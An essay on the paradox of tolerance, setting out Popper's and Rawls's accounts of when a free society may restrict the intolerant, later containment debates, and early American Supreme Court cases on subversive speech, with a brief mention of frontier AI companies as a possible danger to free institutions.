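# When free societies may restrict those who threaten them: Rawls, Popper and the race to build dangerous AI

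## The paradox of tolerance and the questions it raises

The paradox of tolerance is a problem in political philosophy about how a free society should treat people who want to end its freedom. Suppose a party holds rallies, prints newspapers and stands for election while openly promising to close the other newspapers and end elections once in power. If the government leaves the party alone, it may win and do as it promised. But to ban it, the government must itself close newspapers and strike candidates off the ballot. May anyone stop such a party, and if so, when?

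The party in this example is one of the intolerant, the people or groups who reject equal liberty for others and would deny it if they had the power. It threatens the country's free institutions, meaning the constitution, elections, courts, press and protected liberties through which equal citizens govern themselves. By the definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, a government tolerates the party if it disapproves of it, has the power to stop it, and deliberately holds back. A government that is too weak to act, or that likes the party's programme, is therefore not tolerating it.

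### Popper's note

Karl Popper gave the best-known statement of the problem in an endnote to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945, chapter 7, note 4), his attack on fascism and communism. Popper, an Austrian philosopher who had left for New Zealand in 1937, wrote, "Unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance." He argued that if a society tolerates even the intolerant and will not defend itself against them, they will destroy the tolerant, and tolerance with them. He concluded that a tolerant society should claim a right not to tolerate the intolerant.

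In the same note, Popper called it "most unwise" to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as argument can counter them and public opinion can keep them in check. He still claimed the right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their proponents may refuse to argue at all. They may forbid their followers to listen to rational argument, on the ground that it deceives, and teach them to answer it with "their fists or pistols".

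Popular versions often drop this qualification. *The Limits of Toleration* (James Kierstead and Brian Boyd, Open Inquiry, 2022) describes a cartoon, shared on social media for years, that paraphrases most of the paragraph but omits the two sentences containing the qualification. When an editor at Popper's publisher asked in 1978 to reprint some of the passage, Popper insisted on the whole paragraph, because he had proposed the idea "only incidentally and not as my main statement about tolerance".

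Restoring the missing sentences does not quite settle what Popper meant, because the note ends more harshly. He wrote that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law, and that the state should treat incitement to intolerance and persecution as a crime, like incitement to murder or kidnapping. In 2019 the journalist Will Harvie took this to mean that Popper would have banned incitement as well as violence. Kierstead and Boyd answer that the crimes in the comparison are all egregious and violent, and that in Popper's 1981 essay "On Toleration" the duty to tolerate a minority ends when it "begins to act violently". Yet Popper also says in that essay that we must not tolerate even a threat of intolerance once the threat "is getting serious", and that nobody should submit to a party that conspires to abolish democracy, even if it has won a majority. Violence was plainly his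 main worry, but he did not draw the line exactly there, and he left no test for deciding when a threat is serious.

Popper's note sets tolerance beside two other paradoxes. Unlimited freedom, meaning no restraint on anyone, leads to very great restraint because it leaves the bully free to enslave the meek. Unlimited majority rule lets a majority vote for a tyrant. Popper called the paradox of tolerance "less well known", but *Popper's Paradox of Democracy* (2012) applies that description to the paradox of majority rule.

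In each of these paradoxes, a good thing without limits gives somebody the means to abolish it. Popper thought people could easily avoid all of them by asking from the start for a limited kind of government, one that protects its citizens as equals, tolerates everyone prepared to reciprocate, and answers to the public. He considered majority voting the best, though fallible, way to control such a government. More broadly, as Yascha Mounk explains in Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, Popper wanted to replace the old question "Who should rule?" with the question of how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage. That question also applies to laws for suppressing the intolerant, because the next government inherits the power they grant and may itself be intolerant.

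### Is it really a paradox?

If tolerance requires suppressing somebody, the suppressor starts to look intolerant too. Rainer Forst, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, calls this the paradox of drawing the limits. In its most radical version, every line between "us" and the intolerant is itself arbitrary and intolerant, so toleration ends as soon as it begins. Forst replies that this use of "intolerance" confuses denying that we owe others toleration with refusing to put up with that denial. A state that jails a man for burning down a mosque, for example, has not denied anyone's right to worship. Jason Kuznicki, in *On the Paradox of Tolerance*, makes a similar point by distinguishing persecution from a liberal society's defense of itself against deadly violence. He is answering far-right readers who take Popper to have admitted that tolerance is intolerant and conclude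 that they may persecute whomever they please.

This seems right, but Forst adds that it works only if someone can draw the limit in a justifiable way, and the history is discouraging. John Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), one of the classic defences of religious freedom, refused toleration to Catholics, because they were loyal to a foreign authority, and to atheists, because he thought nobody could trust them. More recently, according to Mounk, writers have used Popper's paradox to argue for outlawing the Alternative for Germany, a populist party, for punishing Holocaust deniers in Brazil, and for ending Britain's tolerance of Muslim immigrants from Pakistan. McGuiggan and D'Lima (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same paradox in *The paradox of tolerance*, an essay commissioned by Britain's former Commissioner for Countering Extremism. They argue that Britain's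 emphasis on tolerance and respect has weakened its ability to challenge extremists, and that it needs free speech to do so. A principle that everyone can use against their own opponents does little to identify the dangerous ones. Mounk also complains that the people who choose the targets are almost by definition the powerful, who have always been adept at believing that they defend freedom.

Mounk himself proposes separating the violently intolerant from the rest. A free society must enforce its laws against people who riot, plot coups or attack minorities. It may criticise and shun people who merely hold and voice ugly views, and forbid them to discriminate in commerce, but it may not censor or jail them. The proposal is clear and fairly easy to apply, but it is weak against the party in the opening example, which breaks no law and hurts nobody until it has won.

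The paradox also raises the question of whether Popper was making a claim about logic or a prediction about politics. Karl Svozil, in *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times* (2018), reads Popper's note as a claim about logic, an example of the self-negation that arises in mathematics when a rule applies to itself, and suggests restricting the rule, as mathematicians do. But the rule "tolerate everyone" contains no contradiction, since a society could follow it consistently until it was destroyed. Popper's claim that such a society "must" go under is a prediction about politics.

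Mounk calls the prediction, at least in the cartoon's version, an "empirical falsehood". Fifty years ago a large majority of Americans thought gay sex and interracial marriage deeply immoral. Today a large majority supports same-sex marriage and sees nothing wrong with interracial marriage. Because this change happened in a country with unusually few limits on speech, it is good evidence that intolerant opinions do not win every open debate. It is weaker evidence about organised movements that want power, and it comes from a country whose institutions survived. Popper's example was Germany's Weimar Republic, which in his words "tolerated Hitler; but Hitler did not reciprocate", and whose democratic institutions did not survive 1933.

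In *How fear of future outcomes affects social dynamics* (2016), Podobnik, Jusup and colleagues set out to test Popper's claim by simulating a society of "insiders" who offer benefits to a growing number of "outsiders". Each insider cuts all ties with outsiders once their share of his neighbours passes his personal threshold. Depending on those thresholds and on how fast outsiders assimilated, the society settled into stable coexistence, became mostly outsiders, or fell into open hostility. Coexistence held over a considerable range of settings. The model tests Popper's claim only loosely, because the outsiders are immigrants and nothing in the model makes them intolerant. In the hostile outcome, the insiders' own tolerance collapses after the "radicals" among them and their tacit supporters reach a majority.

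*Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* (2024) is more relevant. In its model, a few intolerant individuals can spread through a tolerant group only under some combinations of inequality and economic stress. But once intolerance is established in one group, the whole population almost always follows, and no later change in the economy brings a fully intolerant population back. The model is too simple to base policy on. Still, if politics resembles it even roughly, Popper's "must" is too strong but his alarm is reasonable, since the loss of tolerance is often avoidable and may be permanent. Timing is then hard to get right, because a government that acts early may suppress people who were never going to win, while one that waits for proof may no longer be able to act.

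### Four ideas from Rawls

Popper gives a free society the right to defend itself but says little about how much danger justifies using that right. The American philosopher John Rawls is more exact. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argues that citizens may restrain the intolerant only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and free institutions are in danger. He later set a stricter standard for restricting political speech, requiring a constitutional crisis in which free institutions can no longer work or protect themselves. These standards rest on four of his ideas.

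The original position is a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society together from behind a "veil of ignorance". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, they know nothing about their personal characteristics or their own conception of a good life. Someone who might turn out to be a Catholic or an atheist would be unlikely to agree to Locke's exclusions.

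The basic liberties are a short list of freedoms that get special protection. Pomona College's *Rawls on liberty* (2006), a teaching handout, lists them as the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, liberty of conscience and freedom of thought, freedom of the person and the right to hold personal property, and freedom from arbitrary arrest and seizure. These liberties cover publishing a pamphlet against the constitution but not running a chemical plant without a permit. That difference matters a good deal when the dangerous activity is an industry.

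The priority of liberty is the rule that a government may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of basic liberty, never for wealth or general welfare. Rawls's example is a bill of rights, which limits what the majority can decide. Voters lose a little political power, but everyone's other liberties become more secure. Under the same rule, a government could not ban a party on the grounds that its strikes slow economic growth.

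A well-ordered society is one whose citizens accept the same principles of justice and whose institutions generally satisfy them. In such a society, for example, officials who lose an election leave office because they consider the rules fair, even if no one could force them out. Rawls develops his principles mainly for a well-ordered society, in which "everyone is presumed to act justly", though he grants that the urgent problems lie outside it. Real countries fall short of this ideal by different amounts, so the theory alone is not enough to judge how much an intolerant party endangers a particular country.

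### Six questions

Some constitutions address the party in the opening example through militant democracy, which allows the state to restrict parties or persons who seek to abolish democracy by democratic means. Other dangers to free institutions involve no party or creed. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, may try to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Such a company may have no wish to harm anyone's liberty and still, if its critics are right about the risk, endanger the institutions that protect everyone's liberty. Asking whether the company is "intolerant" therefore does little to settle whether a free society may restrict it.

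Six questions can be put to any proposed restriction, whether it falls on a sect, a party or a company:

1. Which liberty does it restrict? A ban on a newspaper touches a basic liberty, while a licensing rule for a factory may touch none.
2. Whose liberty is it? Locke's exclusions fell on whole classes of people, most of whom had threatened nobody.
3. On what evidence? Rawls asks for evidence and reasoning that all citizens can accept, so a private revelation or a minister's hunch will not do.
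4. How near is the danger? A harm is imminent when discussion and ordinary law can no longer avert it in time.
5. What milder means exist? Popper's note puts argument and public opinion ahead of force, and the ordinary criminal law already deals with arson and assault.
6. For what purpose, and for how long? Under the priority of liberty, a limit on a basic liberty has to protect basic liberty, and it loses its justification when the danger has passed.

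## Rawls's imagined intolerant sect

In sections 34 and 35 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls develops his rule by imagining that an intolerant religious sect has somehow arisen in a well-ordered society and asking how the other citizens should treat it. He chooses religion because he regards equal liberty of conscience as settled, but he thinks the argument also applies, with suitable changes, to political parties committed to suppressing constitutional liberties and university teachers who reject intellectual freedom. To make the case concrete, suppose the sect makes up 1% of the population, obeys the law, runs schools and a newspaper, and teaches that the state should close every other place of worship once the sect has enough members to force it to.

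Rawls separates three questions that are easy to confuse. Is the sect entitled to complain if others refuse to tolerate it? When do others have a right to refuse? And what should they use that right for?

### Whether the sect may complain

On the first question, Rawls argues that an intolerant sect has no right to complain when others do not tolerate it. He understands a complaint as a good-faith protest that someone has broken a principle both sides accept. People who would close their neighbours' churches do not accept equal liberty, so they cannot appeal to it when the neighbours close theirs.

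The sect can reply that it asks for nothing it denies to others. Its principle is that everyone must obey God and accept the truth, and this binds its own members too. By that principle, a state that closes the sect's church does wrong because it suppresses the truth, while the sect would have suppressed only error. Rawls grants that the principle is perfectly general and that the sect makes no exception in its own favour.

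Rawls replies from the original position, where people do not know which faith they hold. They cannot let one interpretation of religious truth bind everybody, or give one authority the right to settle doctrine. In section 33, he argues that even if each of them were more likely than not to be in the majority, anyone who gambled on it would show that they did not take their own convictions seriously. He adds that even if everyone ought to obey God, it does not follow that any person or institution has the authority to enforce its interpretation of God's commands on someone else. A believer could accept this last argument without the thought experiment.

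The first of these replies will not persuade a sect that is sure of its revelation, since the sect has no reason to settle religious questions by imagining that it doesn't know the answers. This weakness is real but fairly harmless, because very little of Rawls's argument depends on the claim that the sect has no title to complain.

### When others may refuse to tolerate it

Rawls argues that even though the sect cannot complain, others may not treat it as they like. Other citizens may object when the state suppresses it. Similarly, a habitual bicycle thief may be in no position to complain when someone steals his bicycle, but it is still theft, and his neighbours have reason to object. Citizens who object need not speak on the sect's behalf, because it is unjust to take away anyone's equal liberty without sufficient reason. Those who live under a just constitution also have a duty to uphold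 it, even when other people are ready to act unjustly.

Rawls thinks self-protection is a sufficient reason to restrict the sect. Everyone in the original position would agree to a right of self-preservation, since nobody gains by giving it up, and he says that justice does not require people to stand idly by while others destroy the basis of their existence. This leads to his toleration rule, which is that citizens should restrict the sect's freedom only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. A governor who closes the sect's newspaper because it has been looking into his finances, for example, cannot use security as a pretext. Even a sincere fear does not justify restrictions unless there are good reasons for it.

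The rule leaves the ordinary law in place. If members of the sect smash the windows of a synagogue, the police may arrest them at once, because the state may always force the intolerant to respect other people's liberty. Under section 34, an association may run its internal life and discipline as its members wish, provided they have a real choice about staying, and the law does not treat leaving a religion as an offence. The sect may therefore expel a doubter but may not force her to stay. It may also keep preaching that the state should close the other churches, since its intolerance alone is no ground for restricting it.

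Within a few pages, Rawls describes the danger that would justify restricting an intolerant sect in three ways. He speaks of suppression that is "necessary" for the tolerant sects' security, of "considerable risks" to citizens' legitimate interests, and of liberty being "in danger". These are not equivalent, because a risk can be considerable long before suppression is the only way to meet it. The best guide to what he meant is section 34, where he sets the standard of proof for limiting liberty of conscience in general.

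### Evidence that everyone can accept

Rawls thinks everyone agrees that public order and security limit liberty of conscience, because people need some order to practise any religion. But a government may restrict that liberty on this ground only when it reasonably expects damage to public order. Under the public-evidence requirement, it must base this expectation on evidence and ways of reasoning acceptable to all, meaning ordinary observation, common sense, and uncontroversial scientific methods.

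Rawls defends this requirement on grounds of equality. If a government could restrict the sect based on a revelation, or on a theory that only some citizens accept, the people who believed it would have a privileged place over everyone else, and nobody in the original position would consent to that. Rawls does not claim that common sense is always right. He says that the requirement serves the purposes of justice and leaves open what counts as truth in philosophy or science.

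Rawls illustrates the requirement with famous arguments for intolerance. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, justified executing heretics by arguing that corrupting the faith, which is the life of the soul, is a much graver crime than forging money, which merely sustains life. He reasoned that if rulers may justly execute forgers, they may certainly execute heretics. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in the eighteenth century, refused to tolerate religions that teach there is no salvation outside the church. He thought people could not live in peace with neighbours they believed damned and would have to either convert or torment them.

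Rawls rejects both arguments, for different reasons. Aquinas's premises about the soul are dogma, and no commonly recognised way of reasoning can establish them. Rousseau made a prediction about behaviour, which is the right kind of argument, but experience has not supported it. Rawls holds that psychological speculation, however plausible, is not enough to abandon toleration. He thinks Locke made the same kind of mistake as Rousseau in excluding Catholics and atheists. Evidence of a town where Catholics had kept their oaths for fifty years could have answered Locke, but no such evidence could have answered Aquinas. Rawls thinks this difference matters more than where each of them set the limits of toleration, because a person who appeals to public order can always be shown the facts.

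Our sect's newspaper is public evidence of what the sect wants. We need different evidence, such as membership figures or the army's loyalties, to judge whether the sect could ever achieve its aims.

The evidence must also be strong. Rawls says that the damage to public order should be "reasonably certain or imminent". A merely possible harm is not enough, and in some cases even a probable one is not. Because he writes "or", a harm that is still some years away seems to count if it is reasonably certain.

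Rawls does not discuss the difficulty that danger is itself a matter of probability. Suppose every competent observer agrees that the sect has a one-in-five chance of seizing power within ten years. Free institutions are then certainly in danger, but it is far from certain that they will be harmed. Citizens may restrain the sect if "in danger" in section 35 has its ordinary meaning, but not if section 34's demand for near-certainty governs the case. The stricter reading fits Rawls's explanation better, since he says that this demand expresses the high place of liberty of conscience and freedom of thought. But that explanation also suggests a limit to the demand, because it gives no reason to require near-certainty when a restriction affects no liberty of that importance.

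The phrase "where these are not controversial" is also a problem, because read literally it would let one stubborn expert disqualify a whole body of evidence. Rawls probably did not intend that reading. In section 32 he warns that his account of the basic liberties is not a precise criterion for restricting them, and that some reliance on "our sense of balance and judgment" is unavoidable.

One recent article, *Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?*, makes the requirement stricter by treating a threat as actual only when a large majority of citizens sincerely and reasonably believe in it. Rawls does not ask for this. Evidence can be acceptable to all even if most people ignore it, and if the sect became the majority, its victims could never satisfy the condition. The article is more convincing about the drawback of a strict standard. By the time a danger is plain to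 nearly everyone, it is very late to act, and people who take pride in opposing the constitution are then unlikely to give way. The article therefore accepts a weaker test, under which a very plausible warning of harm to the constitution is sufficient if enough people share it on good grounds.

### Why Rawls expects the sect to change

Rawls can set a high threshold for restricting intolerant sects because he expects most of them never to reach it. In his view, people tend to become loyal over time to a just constitution that protects their liberties and benefits them. For example, if a town refuses a sect a permit for its school, the sect sues, and a court whose judges belong to other faiths orders the town to issue the permit, children who attend that school have some reason to think well of courts. Rawls also says that tendencies to injustice call up other forces that work to preserve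 a just arrangement, and that nobody should assume that movements away from free institutions always win. He is considerably more hopeful than Popper, who wrote that unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance.

It is also a psychological conjecture, and Rawls has just faulted Rousseau for relying on one. McKinnon (2013), in *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, suggests that Rawls hopes for this conversion more than he believes in it. But Rawls can fairly be defended, because he uses his conjecture to leave liberty in place, whereas Rousseau used his to take it away. And if Rawls is wrong about a particular sect, the toleration rule still allows citizens to act.

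At least one large historical case fits Rawls's prediction. Locke refused toleration to Catholics in 1689. In a 1998 letter, printed in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005), Rawls counted Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s, together with much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam, among the religions that are not themselves liberal but can support a constitutional democracy. The change took nearly three centuries, and the experience of liberty may not have caused it.

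Rawls allows that a sect may escape the process if it is strong enough at the start to impose its will at once, or if it grows so fast that loyalty has no time to form. He gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the second case. A sect that grows from 1% to 30% of the population doubles about 4.9 times. If it doubles every 25 years, this takes about 120 years, and four or five generations grow up under the constitution in that time. If it doubles every year, this takes just under five years, and a child who was ten at the start is still too young to vote at the end.

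If 3% of each sect's members come to accept equal liberty each year and drop the programme, the slow sect begins to shrink, because it had been growing by only about 2.8% a year. The fast sect still reaches 30%, in about 5.1 years instead of 4.9. It is also hard to detect early, since three years before it reaches 30% it has only about 4%.

Real movements do not double on schedule, if only because they run out of likely recruits, and the 30% figure is arbitrary. Size can also be a poor measure of strength, since a movement with one per cent of the population can be powerful if it includes most of the army's officers.

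Rawls calls the question of what citizens should do about the fast sect a practical dilemma that "philosophy alone cannot resolve", and says that the answer depends on circumstances. If they act at 4%, they suppress people who may never have got much further, but if they wait for 30%, they may be too late. Fast growth removes a reason for confidence, but citizens still have to show that there is a danger before suppression is justified. A sect that grows from 20 members to 640 in five years has doubled five times, but it is still too small to threaten anyone.

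The dilemma is also less stark when a society has ways to gain time. A constitution might require two votes to amend it, with an election between them. This slows every sect and party equally and slightly reduces all citizens' political liberty, but nobody has to decide which beliefs are dangerous.

### For the sake of equal liberty

Rawls's third question was about the purpose of restricting the sect. He answers that citizens should do it to preserve equal liberty under a just constitution, and he denies that this amounts to maximizing liberty. Suppose the sect holds unpopular marches, and the police who guard them could otherwise protect late services at ten other churches. Banning the marches might well increase the total amount of religious liberty, so someone trying to maximize liberty would have to consider it. Rawls would not, because he forbids suppressing some people's liberties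 to give others more, just as he forbids treating people unjustly to increase the sum of advantages.

In section 34, however, Rawls seems to compare quantities of freedom when he writes that a government may limit liberty only to prevent an invasion of freedom "that would be still worse". The two passages are compatible if a restriction must not remove more freedom than it protects, but must also meet two other conditions. It must fall only on the intolerant, and its purpose must be to secure a constitution whose principles they too would accept in the original position. So a government could not close every church of the sect's denomination as a precaution if most of them belong to people who accept equal liberty.

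### Containing unreasonable doctrines

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls expects less from conversion. He remarks in a footnote that doctrines rejecting one or more democratic freedoms are, or seem to be, a permanent fact of life. Citizens must therefore contain them, "like war and disease", to keep them from bringing down just institutions. Badano and Nuti observe in *Politicizing Political Liberalism* (2024) that Rawls's followers have paid surprisingly little attention to the remark.

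Rawls never explains what containing a doctrine involves, and his comparison to disease could support more than one policy, since people vaccinate before a disease appears and quarantine the sick afterwards. In *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior*, Pennanen finds several approaches among Rawls's readers. Some would only decline to argue with people who reject constitutional democracy. Others would have the state suppress a doctrine, but only once it poses a clear and imminent danger to security or stability. The most interventionist would act earlier, to stop the doctrine from spreading.

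Readers usually attribute the second of these positions to Rawls, and his text supports this reading. In the essay that closes the expanded edition, Rawls denies that there are separate accounts of toleration for reasonable and unreasonable doctrines. He says the same principles of justice settle both cases, and he refers the reader to section 35 of *A Theory of Justice*. In the footnote, therefore, he seems to name a task without granting any new power to carry it out.

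### Quong on the rights of unreasonable citizens

The philosopher Jonathan Quong, who works in Rawls's tradition, argues in a 2004 article and in his book *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011) that a liberal state may go further. By Pennanen's account, Quong counts citizens as unreasonable if they reject any of three ideas: that society should be a fair system of cooperation for mutual benefit, that citizens are free and equal, and that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about religion and morals. He also counts citizens as unreasonable if they accept these ideas but do not give them priority in their practical reasoning.

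For Quong, containment aims at the doctrine itself. A state engages in containment when, for example, it overrides parents' choice of a school because the school teaches that some people are not the equals of others. Police who stop the Ku Klux Klan from lynching somebody are protecting that person's basic rights, which can be justified without a theory of containment. Quong holds that unreasonable citizens keep the ordinary rights of citizenship, that reclusive communities such as the Amish pose no threat, and that only extremely compelling reasons can justify restricting basic rights. But he would let the state intervene in such a school even when the threat to stability is relatively low, because the teaching may damage the children's capacity for a sense of justice.

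Quong's second argument is more radical. He argues that rights exist to serve the ideal of free and equal citizens, so they cannot protect activities whose main aim is contrary to that ideal. Freedom of religion, for example, never included a right to set off a bomb in a public square. By the same logic, Nazis who campaign against the equal standing of their fellow citizens are not exercising freedom of speech. Parents who choose a strict religious school are different because they have some reasonable interests at stake, which the state must weigh before it interferes.

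On this view, the imagined sect has no right to use its newspaper to campaign for closing the other churches, even in the first issue, when the sect makes up 1% of the population and has no prospect of power. Rawls would protect the newspaper until it helped to create a real danger.

The best reply to Quong comes from Steiner's *Unreasonableness and Rights*. Steiner argues that a state may prohibit unreasonable conduct because it violates somebody's rights, which a theory of justice must identify independently, and not because it is unreasonable. This justifies prohibiting the bomb, which violates the rights of the people in the square, but not the newspaper, which has so far violated nobody's. Quong therefore cannot extend the case for prohibiting the bomb to the newspaper simply by pointing out that both are hostile to equal citizenship.

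Quong can answer that he does not rely on hostility alone, because he also asks whether there is a case for containment. But then whether containment is justified depends on how serious the threat is, and Pennanen concludes, rightly it seems, that Quong adds no new ground for containment to those Rawls already had. Without the containment condition, Quong would come close to the inference Rawls rejects in section 35, that the state is free to act because the sect has no valid claim.

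It is also doubtful that "unreasonable" identifies the right people to contain. Kelly and McPherson, in *On tolerating the unreasonable* (2001), argue that justice requires acknowledging the claims of people who are morally or philosophically unreasonable, as long as they are politically reasonable. It would be odd to contain a man who thinks every religion but his own is obvious nonsense, and so denies that reasonable people could disagree with him, but who votes all his life to protect the other religions. Quong replies that critics of this kind wrongly assume that people whose views do not count in justifying the laws thereby lose their basic rights. That addresses how such people would be treated, but the label still covers many citizens who do not threaten free institutions. Martha Nussbaum, whom Pennanen also cites, similarly objects that Rawls's own definition excludes major religions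 whose members respect their fellow citizens.

Containment may also backfire. Pennanen draws on Cass Sunstein's work on dissent, which holds that people with fairly moderate views tend to become more extreme when they talk only with one another. If the state closed the sect's newspaper, its readers would still meet in private, with no outsiders there to disagree.

### McKinnon on tolerating people who threaten stability

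McKinnon argues that a liberal state must sometimes tolerate people who really do weaken it. She imagines a just state called Liberalia, whose citizens quarrel about bowler hats. The hats belong to a religion that was once the established one, when the law required men to wear them in public. The "milliners" want to restore that law, while the "secularists" want to ban the hats in public. Some on both sides insult or attack people in the street, and the state punishes them as it would any criminal. McKinnon is interested in the others, who obey the law and campaign peacefully but would impose their will on everyone if they gained power.

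She argues that these people threaten Liberalia's stability, although they violate nobody's rights. As they win converts, fewer citizens willingly support just institutions, and the state must rely more on force to maintain those institutions. They also weaken the self-respect of the people they target. A man in a bowler hat learns that many of his fellow citizens do not regard him as an equal and have no interest in hearing what the hat means to him.

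The state should therefore oppose them. It may, for instance, teach children that leaving a religion is no crime, or outlaw racial discrimination in employment. But it must let the milliners and secularists speak, organise and recruit, even though it has the power to stop them and they would deny others the same freedoms. McKinnon calls this vertical toleration, because the state practises it towards its citizens, and she bases it on the fact that these groups violate nobody's rights.

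The main reply comes from Peter Jones, whose position McKinnon describes and rejects. Jones thinks a liberal state should act as a neutral referee among its citizens. A referee does not disapprove of the players, so the state has nothing to tolerate, and toleration is something citizens practise towards one another. A defender of Jones might add that people who reject equal liberty are not fully reasonable and so do not belong in an ideal society. McKinnon answers that the law-abiding milliners do everything justice requires of them, even if for the wrong reasons, and that there are no thought-crimes in Liberalia. An ideal that excludes such people would also give no guidance to countries where there are many of them. Her argument seems stronger, because Rawls himself places his intolerant sect inside a well-ordered society, and it would be strange for a theory of that society to leave the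 sect out.

McKinnon's example has a weakness. She stipulates that the campaign to change the law will never succeed, and a state assured of that can be patient indefinitely. In a country where the secularists might win, slow erosion of support for free institutions could at some point become the danger that Rawls's toleration rule describes. Her argument does establish that falling support is not yet such a danger, even when it makes those institutions less stable.

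### Where society is not well-ordered

Rawls addresses his rule to people who already have a just constitution and mostly support it. At the other extreme, a dictator who bans a sect because it wants a different dictator can't use Rawls's argument, since there is no equal liberty to preserve. Most countries lie in between, with working courts and elections but also serious injustices.

The right of self-protection and the public-evidence requirement apply unchanged in such countries, because Rawls derives both from the original position and neither depends on the society's being well-ordered. But his confidence in conversion assumes a well-ordered society. Suppose that the sect recruits mainly in a district where the police beat people and the courts ignore the victims. Its members are not benefiting from a just constitution, so there is little reason to expect them to grow loyal to one.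 The sect might then endanger free institutions with fewer members, and sooner.

That seems to be a reason to act earlier, but the same injustice also makes the government a worse judge of the danger. Officials who already mistreat the people in that district will be quick to see a threat in whatever church those people join, and may well be sincere. So citizens of a flawed country have less reason to trust that the sect will become tolerant, and also less reason to believe the authorities when they say it won't. Neither consideration cancels the other. If anything, they make it more important that someone other than the government can check the evidence.

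Badano and Nuti have written the fullest account of containment for societies of this kind. They want the response to vary with the severity of the threat, involve many people and bodies besides the central state, and keep legal repression to a minimum. In earlier work, which *Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?* summarises, they argue that ordinary citizens have a duty to press relatives, friends and colleagues who hold such views to change their minds. They also insist on dealing with the legitimate grievances of people who support anti-democratic movements, without excusing that support. In the example, this would mean reforming the district's police and courts. The inhabitants are entitled to those reforms anyway, and the reforms would take no basic liberty from anyone and might give some sect members a reason to leave.

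Restrictions can also do harm, probably more where trust is already low. *Can Rawlsian Containment of Hateful Viewpoints Be Effective?* points out that containment publicly shows that the state can withdraw a right it had described as equal for all, and that it lets supporters of a hateful movement present themselves as victims. Containment may also outlast the emergency. The article cites Katharine Gelber's finding that counter-terrorism limits on speech introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001 became a "new normal". It proposes to judge containment by comparing how many people visibly spread hateful views before and after it, and by counting how many people, including bystanders, were exposed to the containment. On that measure, a narrow restriction that silences a few organisers may do better than a sweeping one that silences more people, although the before-and-after comparison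 will miss anyone who has merely stopped talking in public.

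## American prosecutions for subversive speech

Rawls's toleration rule lets citizens restrain an intolerant sect once they have good reason to think free institutions are in danger. He later decided that such danger was not enough to justify restricting political speech. He reached this view by studying how American courts had treated subversive advocacy, political speech that defends revolution or unlawful force as a means of political change. The First Amendment to the American constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court decided no important case about it until 1919. Over the next fifty years the Court changed its interpretation of what the amendment protects several times.

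### Six cases

In August 1917, four months after the United States entered the First World War, Charles Schenck had about 15,000 leaflets printed and began mailing them to men who had been drafted. Schenck was general secretary of the Socialist Party in Philadelphia. His leaflet called a conscript little better than a convict and blamed conscription on Wall Street, but it proposed only peaceful measures, such as a petition to repeal the draft law. A jury convicted him under the Espionage Act of conspiring to obstruct recruiting, and he spent six months in prison.

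In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, admitted that Schenck would have been within his rights in peacetime. But he argued that the law does not protect a man who falsely shouts fire in a theatre, and that the question in every case is whether the words create "a clear and present danger" of evils that Congress has a right to prevent. He did not require proof that the leaflet had kept anyone out of the army.

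A week later the Court decided the case of Eugene Debs, who had won almost a million votes as the Socialist candidate for president in 1912. In June 1918 Debs told a crowd in Canton, Ohio, that the master class always declares the wars and the subject class always fights them. He praised three comrades who were in jail for helping a man avoid draft registration. At his trial he told the jury that he abhorred war and would oppose it even if he stood alone, and the judge sentenced him to ten years. In *Debs v. United States*, Holmes (1919) found it enough for a conviction that the speech's "natural and intended effect" would be to obstruct recruiting. President Harding released Debs in December 1921 (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Debs v. United States*).

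Unlike either man, Benjamin Gitlow went to prison for publishing a call for revolution. He was business manager of *The Revolutionary Age*, a New York paper that in July 1919 printed 16,000 copies of a "Left Wing Manifesto". It urged mass strikes that would grow into an uprising, destroy the parliamentary state and set up a dictatorship of the proletariat. It also said that this was "not a problem of immediate revolution", and that the struggle might last for decades. New York had made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force, and a judge sentenced Gitlow to between five and ten years.

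In *Gitlow v. People of New York* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction, although the prosecution had offered no evidence that the manifesto had any effect. The majority reasoned that New York's legislature had judged this kind of advocacy dangerous, and that courts should presume such judgments correct and need not ask whether this particular manifesto was likely to cause harm. It compared such advocacy to a spark that might smoulder and then burst into a conflagration, and said the state could put out the spark without waiting for the fire. Holmes, joined by Justice Louis Brandeis, wrote in dissent that every idea is an incitement, and that this "redundant discourse" had no chance of starting a present conflagration. He added that if the dominant forces of the community were destined in the long run to accept proletarian dictatorship, free speech meant letting it have its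 way.

In 1919 Anita Whitney attended a meeting in Oakland that set up a Californian branch of the Communist Labor Party, where she backed an unsuccessful resolution to seek change through the ballot. California convicted her of joining a group that advocated "criminal syndicalism", roughly the use of crime and violence for political or industrial change. She was sentenced to one to fourteen years in San Quentin, according to the South Dakota Humanities Council's *Brandeis*. The Court upheld her conviction in 1927, and Brandeis concurred only because her lawyers had not asked for a ruling on whether any danger existed. She never served the sentence, because the governor pardoned her later that year.

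Justice Louis Brandeis's separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whitney v. California* helped later dissidents and had more lasting influence than the majority opinion. He distinguished advocacy from incitement, and preparation from attempt. He also tightened Justice Holmes's "clear and present danger" test by requiring the danger to be imminent, meaning that the evil may happen before there is an opportunity for full discussion. If there is time to expose falsehoods by argument, he wrote, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence".

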